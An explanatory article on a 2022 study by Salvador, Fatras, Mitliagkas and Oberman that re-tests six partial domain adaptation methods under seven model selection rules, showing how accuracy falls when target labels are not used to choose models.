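# Ioannis Mitliagkas and co-authors on the reproducible evaluation of partial domain adaptation methods

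## Partial domain adaptation and how its methods were judged before October 2022

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on one kind of data and used on another. An image classifier trained on product photographs of household objects will usually do worse on clip art of the same objects, because colours, backgrounds and textures differ. Researchers call this difference domain shift. The labelled images a model learns from are the source domain, and the different kind of images it must then classify are the target domain. In unsupervised domain adaptation, developers have the target images during training but not their labels, since labelling is slow and expensive.

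Most of this work assumes that the two domains contain the same classes. In partial domain adaptation (PDA), the target classes are a subset of the source classes, and the developer does not know which classes are in the subset or how many. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2018) explained the practical need for PDA in *Partial Adversarial Domain Adaptation*. Someone with a small unlabelled collection can rarely find a labelled one with exactly the same classes, but a very large public dataset such as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, may well include them all.

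Over the next four years, research groups published a series of PDA methods and reported much higher accuracy than Cao and colleagues had. In *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods*, Salvador, Fatras and colleagues (2022) re-tested six of these methods. They objected to how the field had judged its progress, because the original papers had mostly used target labels to pick their best models, even though the problem assumes those labels are unavailable. Ioannis Mitliagkas, of the Université de Montréal and the Mila institute, is the third of the paper's four authors.

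### Negative transfer

The usual remedy for domain shift is alignment. A neural network classifies an image by first converting it into a list of numbers, called its features. Alignment trains the network to produce similar features for source and target images, in the hope that a classifier trained on source features will also work on target features.

In PDA this can backfire. The standard test uses Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects, with 65 classes in the source domain and 25 of those in the target domain. If all classes were the same size, about three-fifths of the source images would belong to the 40 classes missing from the target. A network that made source and target features indistinguishable would then have to match about three-fifths of the target images to those 40 classes, and the classifier would mislabel those images.

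Negative transfer occurs when adaptation lowers accuracy on the target images below that of a source-only model, which is trained on source images without adaptation. Cao and colleagues compared plain adversarial alignment with a source-only model on the twelve Office-Home tasks, each of which pairs one style of image with another. The source-only model averaged 53.71% accuracy on the target images, and adversarial alignment averaged 47.39%.

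### Six methods

Adversarial alignment trains two networks against each other. A discriminator predicts an image's domain from its features. Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce its error, and adjusts the network that produces the features to increase that error while still classifying source images correctly. Once the discriminator does no better than chance, the features contain little information about the domain.

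PADA, the method of Cao and colleagues, keeps this scheme and adds a weight for each source class:

γ = (1/nₜ) Σᵢ ŷᵢ

Here nₜ is the number of target images and ŷᵢ is the classifier's list of class probabilities for target image i. The weight of a class is its average predicted probability over all target images. Cao and colleagues divide every weight by the largest, so that the top class has weight 1. They then weight each source image by the weight of its class in both the classification loss and the discriminator's loss. Few target images should look like members of the extra source classes, so those classes should lose influence on training. The average accuracy on Office-Home rose to 62.06%. When Cao and colleagues removed the weights from the discriminator alone, it fell to 52.13%, below the source-only model, which suggests that matching the extra classes was the main source of harm.

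*A Balanced and Uncertainty-aware Approach for Partial Domain Adaptation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents BA3US, which also uses class weights but mainly changes the target side. It adds source images to the target batches so that the two sides being aligned contain more similar sets of classes. With batches of 36, it starts by adding nine source images and reduces the number to zero as the features improve. Another loss term evens out the probabilities given to the wrong classes on source images. When the first class is correct, the standard loss is the same for probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as for 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the 0.3 indicates a confusion that can spread to nearby target images.

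SAFN uses neither a discriminator nor class weights. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Larger Norm More Transferable*, noticed that the feature vectors of target images have much smaller norms (lengths) than those of source images. Their training penalty pulls each image's norm towards its previous value plus a fixed step, so norms grow gradually in both domains. Because nothing forces target images to match the source distribution, extra source classes should reduce accuracy less. In their test on the task from artistic images to real-world photographs, including the extra classes lowered accuracy by 21.9 points for plain adversarial alignment, 12.2 for PADA and 8.5 for SAFN.

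JUMBOT and MPOT use optimal transport, which treats each set of features as a pile of mass and moves one pile onto the other so as to minimize the mass moved times the distance, summed over all pairs of points. Minimizing this sum during training draws matched images together. The exact version must move all the mass, which is a problem for PDA. Fatras, Séjourné and colleagues (2021), in *Unbalanced minibatch Optimal Transport; applications to Domain Adaptation*, illustrate this with ten source points split evenly between two classes and ten target points split three to seven. Any complete matching must pair at least two source points with target points of the other class. The full table of distances is also too large for memory, so practitioners solve the problem on small random batches, whose class proportions differ even more.

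JUMBOT therefore uses unbalanced transport, which replaces the requirement to move all the mass with a penalty of strength τ for failing to do so. Distant points can then stay unmatched. *Optimal transport meets noisy label robust loss and MixUp regularization* (2022) notes a drawback, which is that there is one more hyper-parameter to choose well.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Mini-batch Optimal Transport via Partial Transportation*, made the relaxation more explicit. Their method, MPOT, moves only a set fraction s of the mass. On Office-Home, they report 62.09% accuracy for ordinary transport on small batches, barely above the source-only model's 61.40%. The unbalanced version reaches 75.96% and the partial one 77.98%.

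*Adversarial Reweighting for Partial Domain Adaptation* (AR), by Gu, Yu and colleagues in 2021, combines the two ideas. It addresses a weakness in PADA, whose weights come from the classifier's predictions on target images. Those predictions are least reliable where domain shift is largest. On DomainNet, a harder dataset, PADA averaged 37.41%, against 51.96% for the source-only model. Gu and colleagues then set by hand the share of weight that fell on extra source classes. In one task, from synthetic to real images, alignment became worse than no alignment once that share reached about 0.1, and the classifier's predictions put it above 0.3. AR instead learns a separate weight for every source image. A discriminator estimates the optimal-transport distance between the weighted source features and the target features, and the weights are adjusted to reduce it. The weights then enter only the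 classification loss, so a wrong weight no longer pulls target features towards the wrong class.

### Choosing a model without target labels

Each of these methods has hyper-parameters, which are settings that training does not determine, such as the strength of a penalty or the fraction s. Training also produces many intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. Model selection means choosing the hyper-parameter values and which checkpoint to keep.

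In ordinary supervised learning, developers routinely hold back some labelled images and keep the model that classifies them best. In PDA, they can't do this with target images because they don't have the labels. Testing on held-back source images instead measures accuracy in the wrong domain and, in the Office-Home case, partly on 40 classes that are absent from the target data.

These decisions affect accuracy considerably. In ordinary domain adaptation, where both domains share their classes, Nguyen and colleagues found that target accuracy peaked when s was between 0.5 and 0.7 on Office-Home and between 0.8 and 0.9 on images of digits, and fell on either side. A developer without target labels cannot see where that peak is. Training for longer can also make results worse, as Cao and colleagues found that target error rose during training with plain adversarial alignment.

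Importance-weighted cross-validation is a label-free rule for choosing hyper-parameters, meaning that it uses no target labels, as the problem requires. It estimates target error from errors on labelled source images, giving more weight to source images that resemble target ones. It assumes that the relation between image and label is the same in both domains, and it needs a good estimate of the resemblance. Cao and colleagues report using it.

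### What the original papers did

Salvador and colleagues reviewed the six papers and their official code. ORACLE is their name for selection by accuracy on all target labels. The table follows their summary and adds the average accuracy published for each method on partial Office-Home. The bottleneck is a layer that compresses the features before classification.

| Method | Hyper-parameter tuning | Checkpoint | Bottleneck | Runs per task | Published average (%) |
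|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PADA | importance-weighted cross-validation, few details | ORACLE | linear | 1 | 62.06 |
| SAFN | unknown | ORACLE | non-linear | 3 | 71.83 |
| BA3US | unknown | ORACLE | linear | 3 | 75.98 |
| AR | importance-weighted cross-validation, few details | ORACLE | non-linear | 1 | 78.29 |
| JUMBOT | ORACLE | last | linear | 1 | 75.47 |
| MPOT | unknown | ORACLE | linear | 3 | 77.98 |

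All six sets of results depended on target labels. Five groups kept the checkpoint with the highest target accuracy. The JUMBOT group kept the last checkpoint but had tuned its hyper-parameters on target labels. Kilian Fatras, who led the JUMBOT work, is also the second author of the 2022 paper, so its criticism applies to his own earlier practice.

For the five checkpoint cases, Salvador and colleagues cite the relevant place in the published code, such as line 240 of PADA's training script. Some of the papers also disclose the practice; Nguyen and colleagues, for example, state in their section on ordinary domain adaptation that they report the accuracy of the "best performing checkpoint". The entry for BA3US is less certain. The pseudo-code that Liang and colleagues printed keeps the model whose predictions on target images have the lowest entropy, meaning they are the most confident.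 That would be a legitimate rule because it uses no labels, but Salvador and colleagues read the code itself as using target accuracy. A smaller conflict concerns PADA, where the summary counts one run per task but Cao and colleagues mention three random experiments.

Choosing a checkpoint this way inflates the result. Target accuracy fluctuates during training, and the published figure is its peak, which a user without labels would reach only by luck. Xu and colleagues noted that the PADA results came from the best-performing models, with predictions on ten crops of each image. For a fairer comparison, they added a second set of results for their own method, SAFN, which averaged 73.56%, compared with 71.83% for the first set.

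Differences in architecture also made the methods harder to compare. AR used a special classifier layer in place of the usual linear one, though Gu and colleagues also reported results with a linear layer. On Office-Home, a simple baseline without AR's weights scored 70.72% with the linear layer and 74.68% with the special one. That gain of about four points is larger than the gap between several of the methods in the table.

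Researchers also tended to copy rivals' published scores instead of rerunning their methods. Liang and colleagues took some baseline results from an earlier paper, and Nguyen and colleagues took several from the JUMBOT paper. Yet scores for the same method could differ widely between papers. For the source-only model on Office-Home, Cao and colleagues report 53.71% and Liang and colleagues report 61.35%, with the same type of network and the same classes. PADA's 62.06% is more than eight points above the lower figure but less than one point above the higher. Comparing scores across papers therefore meant comparing laboratories as well as methods.

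### Earlier re-evaluations

Researchers had already faced this problem in a neighbouring field, domain generalization, where a model learns from several labelled domains and must work on a new one without having seen any of its images, labelled or unlabelled. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) put nine algorithms through the same tests on seven datasets, with three rules for model selection. They tried 20 random hyper-parameter settings for each algorithm in each test and repeated the entire study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

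The baseline simply pooled the training domains and minimized the average error. When carefully implemented, it matched or beat the best published results. On the domain-generalization version of Office-Home, its average accuracy was 67.5%, compared with the previous best of 65.5%. Salvador and colleagues summarize the 2021 conference version as finding that no method beat the baseline by more than one percentage point.

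Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm without a rule for model selection is incomplete, and that whoever proposes the algorithm should supply the rule. They still saw some use for selecting models on test labels, known as oracle selection, because an incomplete algorithm may be a useful step in research and an oracle result can show that a good model exists among the candidates, even if nobody yet knows how to find it. But they did not regard it as valid benchmarking, and they asked researchers to label such results clearly and to limit access to the test data. In their own oracle tests, they allowed 20 queries per algorithm and considered only the final checkpoint, which would have ruled out the common PDA practice of keeping whichever checkpoint scored best on the target labels.

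Their remedy does not carry over directly to PDA. A developer with several labelled domains can hold one out to imitate the unseen one, but PDA normally offers a single source domain, so a selection rule has to draw on unlabelled target images. Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim turned to re-evaluation in unsupervised domain adaptation itself, with *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* (2021) and *Benchmarking Validation Methods for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022). Like Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, they searched hyper-parameters at random and gave every method the same number of runs, so that no method could score higher merely because its inventors had tried more settings.

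## The 2022 study: seven selection rules under one protocol

Salvador and colleagues applied this kind of re-test to PDA. They trained the six methods and a source-only model on one network architecture, then used seven rules to choose among the resulting models. Four of the rules use no target labels, two use a small number, and ORACLE uses all of them. Each accuracy figure in the study is therefore for one method combined with one rule, such as PADA with models chosen by entropy.

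### Authors and versions

Tiago Salvador and Kilian Fatras, both postdoctoral researchers in Montréal, contributed equally to the paper. Salvador studied numerical methods for partial differential equations under Adam Oberman at McGill University before turning to computer vision. Fatras wrote his doctoral thesis on optimal transport and worked in Montréal under Oberman and Mitliagkas. In his CV, Fatras traces the study to earlier research in which he, Hiroki Naganuma and Mitliagkas combined optimal transport with a noise-resistant loss and MixUp, which trains a network on blends of images. They reported leading results, but several leading methods had used different evaluation protocols, which in Fatras's view made comparisons between them unfair.

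Mitliagkas became an associate professor with tenure at the Université de Montréal in June 2022. In September, a month before the paper came out, he started part-time work at Google Brain. He works mainly on optimization and the dynamics of games, but he also lists generalization and domain adaptation on his website. He had earlier written a related study, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), with Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and others. It examined quantities meant to predict how well a network will do on new data, and found that their apparent reliability depended strongly on the experimental conditions.

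Oberman, the fourth author, is a professor of mathematics and statistics at McGill who has also worked on optimal transport. The AI safety organisation LawZero's profile of him mentions a 2025 grant for his move into AI safety.

The four released the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 3 October 2022. They presented a short version that year at the Workshop on Distribution Shifts at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research published the paper in 2023. The number of algorithms is given as seven in the workshop abstract and six in the journal abstract. The seven "PDA methods" in the October 2022 text include the source-only model, so the later count most likely just leaves out this baseline. One main finding is also worded more firmly in the journal abstract, where a single pairing of method and rule "performs well" on both datasets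 rather than "performs reasonably well", as in the workshop abstract.

### The four label-free rules

Source accuracy (S-ACC) is the share of held-back source images that a model classifies correctly:

S-ACC = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ĉᵢ = yᵢ]

Here m is the number of held-back source images, ĉᵢ is the predicted class of image i, and yᵢ is its true class. The bracket equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The developer keeps the model with the highest value, in the hope that it will also do best on target images. Saito, Kim and colleagues argue in *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) that source error is a poor guide to target error when the domains differ widely. PDA adds another difficulty, because PADA and similar methods deliberately reduce the influence of extra source classes on training. A model may therefore get worse at those classes, which lowers its S-ACC but not its target accuracy.

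Target entropy (ENT) measures how uncertain a model's predictions on target images are:

ENT = −(1/nₜ) Σᵢ Σ꜀ ŷᵢ꜀ log ŷᵢ꜀

In this formula, nₜ is the number of target images and ŷᵢ꜀ is the predicted probability that target image i belongs to class c. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. The developer keeps the model with the lowest average entropy, assuming confident predictions are usually right.

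Saito and colleagues built a small example in which this assumption fails. They drew source points from two clusters, one for each class, and made a target domain by shifting one cluster, so that the other class had no counterpart in the target. They trained one small network with adversarial alignment and another on source points alone. The aligned network matched many target points to the wrong class with great confidence. Its entropy was very low, so ENT would have picked it over the better, unadapted network. A model that put every target image in the same class with complete certainty would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

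Deep embedded validation (DEV) estimates target error from source labels. You, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* from importance-weighted cross-validation, the older rule that Cao and colleagues report using for PADA. On their poster about DEV, You and colleagues call the older rule unstable because the variance of its estimate has no upper limit. A few source images with very large weights can determine the estimate.

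To score a model with DEV, the developer converts source and target images into that model's features and trains a second, smaller classifier to tell the two domains apart. The output of this classifier determines the weight of each held-back source image x:

w(x) = (nₛ/nₜ) × P(target | x) / P(source | x)

An image that looks as though it came from the target domain has a large weight. The ratio nₛ/nₜ corrects for the different numbers of source and target images used to train the domain classifier. The developer multiplies the model's loss ℓ on each held-back source image by that image's weight, then averages the products to estimate the loss on target images.

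DEV then reduces the variance with a correction that statisticians call a control variate. In theory the weights average exactly 1, but in a finite sample they may not, and the size of the deviation says something about the error in the estimate:

DEV = mean(wℓ) + η × (mean(w) − 1), where η = −Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w)

Suppose the average weighted loss is 0.60, the average weight is 1.2, and η is −0.5. The weights are too large on average, which has probably inflated the loss, so the correction lowers the estimate to 0.50. The developer keeps the model with the lowest corrected estimate.

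DEV's estimate is sound only if images with the same features have the same labels in both domains. Negative transfer breaks that condition. For example, alignment may place target images of bottles among the features of source mugs, a class absent from the target. The source mugs then have large weights and the model classifies them correctly, so the estimated target error is low even though the model labels every bottle a mug. Another problem arises when alignment makes the two domains indistinguishable. The domain classifier can then do no better than guess, so every weight is close to 1 and DEV becomes an ordinary measure of source error. Saito and colleagues add the practical objection that the model used to compute the weights has its own hyper-parameters.

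Soft neighbourhood density (SND) is the alternative that Saito and colleagues proposed to avoid the failure in their example. They reasoned that even an unadapted network places many target images of the same class near one another, and that good adaptation should preserve these neighbourhoods or tighten them. The calculation starts from the list of class probabilities for each target image, scaled to length 1. The similarity Sᵢⱼ of two images is the dot product of their scaled lists, so identical predictions have a similarity of 1. For each image i, the similarities to all other target images then become a set of proportions that sum to 1:

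Pᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Sᵢₖ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how quickly more distant images lose influence. Saito and colleagues fixed it at 0.05 in all their experiments. At that value, an image with a similarity of 0.8 counts about one fifty-fifth as much as an image with a similarity of 1. The score is the average entropy of these proportions:

SND = −(1/nₜ) Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

The developer keeps the model with the highest SND value but the lowest ENT value, because ENT measures how widely an image's probabilities are spread over classes, while SND measures how widely its similarity is spread over neighbours. If 100 target images have identical predictions and all others are far away, each has 99 equally similar neighbours and an entropy of about 4.6. If poor adaptation splits the group into ten clusters of ten, each image has nine such neighbours and the entropy falls to about 2.2.

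By the same arithmetic, merging two groups of 100 into one raises the entropy to about 5.3, although the classifier can no longer separate them. A network that gives the same output for every target image gets the highest possible score. Saito and colleagues knew about this second problem and advised developers to check that the model still classifies source images well. SND also does not check whether the class labels are correct, so a tight group of bottles scores equally well if the model labels them all as mugs. Even so, Saito and colleagues reported that SND came close to the best possible choice in 80% of their cases, which included PDA tasks.

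### Rules that use target labels

ORACLE, 1-SHOT and 100-RND all measure accuracy on labelled target images and differ only in how many they use. Salvador and colleagues included ORACLE as an upper bound for the other rules and to check their results against published ones. They justified the two small labelled sets by arguing that a company is unlikely to deploy a model without estimating its accuracy, which requires target labels.

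1-SHOT uses one image per target class, or 25 images on Office-Home and six on VisDA, the study's other dataset. Each image therefore changes the score by 4 percentage points on Office-Home and almost 17 on VisDA. 100-RND, which uses 100 random images, is less coarse, but its estimate for a model with a true accuracy of 70% still has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Some of that error cancels out when a developer compares models on the same images.

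These labels also help identify which source classes are absent from the target domain, which PDA assumes is unknown. A developer with one labelled image from every target class would know exactly which source classes are extra and could remove them before training. A hundred randomly chosen labelled images would reveal almost as much on a dataset with 25 target classes. The two rules test how much a few labels help with model selection, but a developer might benefit more from using those labels in another way.

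### Datasets and training

Office-Home has four kinds of image: artistic images, clip art, product photographs and real-world photographs. Each of its 12 tasks is to adapt a model from one kind to another. VisDA has 12 classes, six of them in the target domain. Its two tasks are to adapt a model from synthetic renderings to real photographs and from real photographs to synthetic renderings.

All methods used ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, with a linear bottleneck. This removed the differences in architecture between the original papers, but SAFN and AR lost the non-linear bottlenecks of their published versions. One difference remained in the training batches. JUMBOT and MPOT depend on batches with equal numbers of images from each source class, so they kept them. The other methods drew source images at random.

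Salvador and colleagues trained on 80% of the source images and held back 20% for the rules that need source labels. They used the same split for every method and rule. Otherwise, a model chosen by ENT could have trained on more data than one chosen by S-ACC, and the extra images would have caused part of the difference between the rules.

For each method, Salvador and colleagues first trained one model per hyper-parameter setting on a single task from each dataset, and used each of the seven rules to choose a setting. They then trained the method with the chosen settings on all tasks, once with each of the seeds 2020, 2021 and 2022. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the images. The rule that had chosen the setting also chose the checkpoint, and they reported that checkpoint's accuracy on the target images. They trained 2,547 models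 in total.

### Removing runs that failed to train

Some settings of JUMBOT and MPOT produced networks that had learned almost nothing by the end of training. Such networks can score very well under label-free rules, especially SND, because it rewards identical outputs. Salvador and colleagues therefore discarded any run whose source accuracy was below 90% of the source-only model's, and applied the selection rule to the rest.

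The effect could be very large. For JUMBOT with SND, target accuracy was 17.67% without the filter and 55.16% with it.

The filter uses no target labels, so a developer could apply it in practice, and it follows the advice Saito and colleagues had given about SND. But it means the study tested SND combined with a minimum source accuracy, not SND alone, and someone has to choose the cut-off, which was 90% here. A strict cut-off could also remove good PDA models, because source accuracy includes the extra source classes, which a successful method may have learned to neglect.

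### Unequal searches and shared settings

Unlike the earlier re-evaluations, the study did not give every method the same number of trials. Salvador and colleagues tried every combination on a grid of values for each method, and the grids differ greatly in size. PADA has five settings and MPOT has 240, more than half of the 444 in the published grids. The paper's text gives the total as 468. Salvador and colleagues acknowledge that unequal searches could seem unfair, but reply that in most applications people want the best method available, and that a full search for each method shows which one that is.

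This is a reasonable answer for a developer who can do 240 training runs, but a less convincing basis for comparing how well methods perform without target labels. A large grid is an advantage under ORACLE, because additional settings can only raise the best score on the tuning task. Under a label-free rule it can be a disadvantage, because each additional setting is another chance for a bad model to score well, as the failed JUMBOT and MPOT runs did. A large grid can therefore widen the selection gap (target accuracy under ORACLE minus target accuracy under another rule) even if the method is no harder to tune than its rivals. 1-SHOT also produces ties, since six labelled images allow only seven different scores and many of the 240 settings must share one.

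Salvador and colleagues tuned on only one task per dataset, artistic images to clip art for Office-Home and synthetic to real images for VisDA, and reused the chosen settings on the other tasks. They argue that tuning every task would have required far more computing for no clear benefit. The JUMBOT group had done the same and found that its settings carried over. Salvador and colleagues suspect that settings carry over because good ones implicitly contain information about how many source classes are missing from the target.

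If they are right, the benchmark is easier than real use, because all 12 Office-Home tasks have the same 25 target classes. A developer with a new collection of images would have no related task with the same number of missing classes to draw on.

Reusing settings also makes the averages less informative about the rules than they appear. For each method, an Office-Home average over 12 tasks and three seeds depends on a single choice of hyper-parameters, made from one run per setting, so an unlucky choice affects all 36 final runs. The spread between seeds measures how much the final training varies, but not whether the rule would pick the same setting if the search were repeated. ORACLE is also not a strict upper bound outside the tuning task, because its setting is the best one for artistic images to clip art, and a setting chosen by a different rule may do better on another task.

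### BenchmarkPDA

Salvador and colleagues released their software as BenchmarkPDA, a framework for the neural network library PyTorch. It covers the datasets and the PDA methods, which they adapted from the original research groups' published code. They invited other researchers to contribute new methods and selection rules.

Testing a new method under the study's protocol requires a grid of settings, a search on each tuning task, and final runs on all 14 tasks. Testing a new selection rule takes less computation, because researchers can calculate its scores from the predictions and features of existing checkpoints. They need further training only if the rule selects a setting that no other rule had selected. The group's GitHub page, oberman-lab, lists BenchmarkPDA as a public repository.

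## What the re-test found

### Reproducing the published scores

Under ORACLE, the rule closest to what the original groups had done, Salvador and colleagues matched or beat most of the published averages on Office-Home. They obtained 77.31% for MPOT, against 77.98% in the original paper. Faulty code is therefore unlikely to explain the much lower scores that the same software produced under other rules.

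SAFN was the main exception. With the common architecture it reached only 63.30%, more than eight points below its published 71.83%. When Salvador and colleagues used SAFN's own architecture, which has a non-linear bottleneck, it reached 74.72%. That gain of more than 11 points is larger than the 6.5 points that separated SAFN from the best published method. SAFN may be unusually sensitive to this choice because it acts on the lengths of the feature vectors that the bottleneck produces. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with adaptation, since a better bottleneck could help a source-only model too.

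AR also did better with its own architecture, but by less. The common architecture allows a fair comparison of selection rules for a single method, but it puts SAFN, and to a lesser extent AR, at a disadvantage against the other methods.

### Gains over the source-only model

To tell whether adaptation helped, one has to subtract the source-only model's accuracy from the method's accuracy, with both models chosen by the same selection rule. The rule has to be the same because the source-only model's accuracy also depends on which settings and checkpoint are chosen.

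On Office-Home, MPOT gained about 15 points over the source-only model under ORACLE but only about one point under DEV. Under SND it scored about 13 points below the source-only model, which is severe negative transfer. The source-only model fell only from about 62% under ORACLE to about 60% under SND, so nearly all of the change in the gap came from MPOT.

With SND, BA3US kept a gain of about 16 points, roughly what MPOT achieved with access to every target label. MPOT led BA3US by two points in the published averages, but under SND, BA3US led by about 29 points.

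Saito and colleagues had already seen this dependence on the pairing when they tested four other adaptation methods on three partial Office-Home tasks. When they used ENT to choose models for neighbourhood clustering, which trains the network to group similar target images, accuracy averaged half a point below that of the best available model. For minimum class confusion, a method that discourages predictions split between classes, the gap was almost 16 points. They suggest that ENT suits neighbourhood clustering because the training preserves the groups of similar target images, so a confident prediction is more likely to be right.

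Gains can also disappear in ordinary domain adaptation. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compared selection rules on a million checkpoints from ten adaptation methods. On a 126-class version of DomainNet, plain adversarial alignment averaged about 57% when they selected models by target accuracy, compared with about 50% for the source-only model. When they selected by source accuracy, the gain disappeared, because this rule selected the network as it was before adaptation. The same happened with five of the other nine methods.

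The failure with source accuracy is much safer than MPOT's failure with SND. A developer who uses source accuracy may waste computing time and end up with an unadapted model, while one who uses SND with MPOT may deploy a model far worse than the one they started with.

### The 30-point drop

Salvador and colleagues say in their abstract that accuracy falls by up to 30 percentage points without target labels for model selection. This figure comes from MPOT on Office-Home, where accuracy was 46.92% with SND and 77.31% with ORACLE. MPOT also had the largest drop on VisDA, about 25 points, from 86.95% with ORACLE to 61.62% with DEV.

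The 30-point loss reported in the abstract is the worst among 48 combinations of six methods, four label-free rules and two datasets. Tests by Saito and colleagues give some idea of more typical losses. Averaged over their four methods and three partial Office-Home tasks, the gap to the best available model was 1.3 points for SND, 4.6 for source accuracy, 6.8 for DEV and 7.2 for ENT.

The figure also depends on a single choice of settings for MPOT, which SND might not repeat in a new search. Still, there are other large failures, including one with ENT. Saito and colleagues compared models trained with plain adversarial alignment on the partial task from real-world photographs to artistic images. ENT selected a model with 35.1% accuracy, while SND selected one with 70.8%.

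The drops are so large partly because model selection keeps only the top-ranked model. Musgrave and colleagues give the example of a rule whose scores rise perfectly with accuracy except for one model, which has the highest score and an accuracy of 0%. The rule is useless because the developer keeps that model. MPOT's large grid offered many chances for such an exception.

The filter that removed failed runs could not remove every bad model either. It required a minimum accuracy on source images, but a network can classify those well and still confuse target images. Saito and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks to put every target image in the same class without losing accuracy on source images. These networks received much higher SND scores than an unadapted one, and none of the other label-free rules ranked the unadapted network first either. MPOT's failure was less extreme,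 since a network that put all target images in one class would score far below 46.92%. But a network that merged only some of the target classes could also have passed the filter and received a high SND score. This would explain the result, though the accuracy figures alone cannot confirm it.

### Is JUMBOT with SND the only pair that works?

Salvador and colleagues concluded that only one pair of method and label-free rule, JUMBOT with SND, performs well on both datasets. This conclusion depends on what counts as performing well, which they do not define.

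BA3US with ENT has smaller selection gaps than JUMBOT with SND on both datasets, at about 2.6 points on Office-Home and 2.1 on VisDA. It is the better pair if performing well means coming close to what the method could achieve with target labels. But its accuracy on VisDA is much lower than that of JUMBOT with SND, even though ENT selects nearly the best BA3US model there.

A developer who wants an accurate classifier would naturally compare methods by accuracy, which favours JUMBOT. The selection gap is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a selection rule can be trusted with a given method. Because both standards are reasonable, the claim that only one pair of method and rule works needs a stated threshold, such as a minimum gain over the source-only model on each dataset.

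Salvador and colleagues needed target labels to see which of 24 pairs of adaptation method and label-free rule had done best. Although JUMBOT with SND needs no labels to choose a model, nobody could have chosen the pair itself without them. With 24 candidates and only two datasets, one pair might do well on both partly by luck. Fixing the pair in advance and testing it on a third dataset would give much stronger evidence.

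The pair also depends on the filter for failed runs. Without it, SND had picked a failed run for JUMBOT. In tests on ordinary adaptation by Musgrave and colleagues, SND consistently did worse than all the other rules. They measured how well each rule's scores ranked checkpoints by target accuracy, with extra weight on checkpoints that had a high score or high accuracy. For one adversarial method on the Office-Home task from clip art to real-world photographs, the correlation was −81.9 on a scale from −100 to 100, so SND tended to score worse models higher. These results do not directly contradict SND's success with JUMBOT, which was not among the ten methods tested, but they make it hard to recommend SND for a method on which nobody has tested it.

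### Conflicting results for DEV

DEV did badly in the re-test, as MPOT's results on both datasets illustrate. Its developers, You and colleagues, had reported that it worked almost perfectly for PDA. They used it to tune PADA on Office-31, a collection of office objects, with 31 source classes and 10 target classes. The models that DEV selected averaged 93.15% accuracy, against 93.34% for models selected with target labels. Models selected by source error averaged 87.23%, and those selected by the older importance-weighted rule averaged 89.36%.

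Office-31 is an easier dataset than Office-Home or VisDA. On two of the six tasks, the DEV-selected model classified every target image correctly, and even the poor models selected by source error averaged 87% accuracy. But this doesn't fully explain DEV's success, because a poor selection could still lower accuracy substantially. On the task from Amazon product images to webcam photographs, the model selected by source error had 70.17% accuracy, while the one selected by DEV had 87.80%, the same as selection with target labels.

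The searches also differed in size. You and colleagues tried five learning rates and five values for how often PADA updates its class weights, so DEV had 25 combinations to choose from. For MPOT, Salvador and colleagues gave it 240. They also changed the classifier DEV uses to tell source features from target features, replacing You and colleagues' small neural network with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. DEV's weights are ratios of probabilities, and a support vector machine does not produce probabilities directly, so its output has to be converted. The conversion might have affected the weights, but only a rerun with both classifiers could establish how much.

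Kaichao You and colleagues argue that PDA suits DEV because every target class also exists in the source domain and the extra source classes should receive small weights. They plotted the average weight of each class for PADA and mostly found this pattern. One extra class, desktop computers, had a high weight, and they point out that PADA often confuses it with laptops and monitors, which are in the target domain. Office-Home has 65 source classes, which creates more opportunities for such confusion.

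Saito and colleagues had obtained poor results for DEV on partial Office-Home before the 2022 study. The models it selected averaged 60.5%, below the 62.7% for models selected by source accuracy and well below the best possible 67.3%. The researchers had held back only three source images per class, a small sample for a method that relies on weighted averages. When they held back ten in a test on ordinary adaptation, DEV still did not follow target accuracy well.

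Musgrave and colleagues identify a more specific weakness in DEV's correction term. The formula divides by the variance of the weights, so the coefficient η can become enormous when the weights are nearly equal. Suppose the average weighted loss is 0.6, the average weight is 1.1 and η is −50. The correction is then −5, and the estimated loss is −4.4, although a real loss cannot be negative. Since the developer keeps the model with the lowest estimate, one checkpoint with an error like this can be chosen over all those with realistic estimates. They observed DEV scores that approached infinity on an Office-Home task. A larger search is more likely to include at least one such score, which may help explain why DEV worked with 25 combinations and failed with 240.

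Researchers who tested rules they had proposed themselves often found that those rules did best. Kaichao You and colleagues found that DEV was the best rule that uses no target labels, Saito and colleagues found the same for SND, and two of the three new rules that Musgrave and colleagues proposed led their rankings in various settings. Salvador and colleagues did not propose a rule, so they had less reason to favour one. Their results and those of Saito and colleagues both suggest that DEV's success on Office-31 does not carry over to Office-Home.

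### Selection with a few target labels

A small number of target labels removed most of the loss in accuracy. Salvador and colleagues report that 100-RND, which uses 100 random labelled target images, came within one percentage point of ORACLE in almost all cases. An exception was MPOT on Office-Home, which reached 73.06%, 4.25 points below ORACLE. The 100 labels still recovered about 26 of the 30 points that MPOT had lost under SND.

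1-SHOT, with one labelled image per target class, was less reliable. Sampling error explains much of the difference. If a model's true accuracy is p and a developer measures it on n random images, the standard error of the measurement is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model with a true accuracy of 75%, this gives:

| Rule and dataset | Labelled images | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-SHOT on VisDA | 6 | 17.7 |
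| 1-SHOT on Office-Home | 25 | 8.7 |
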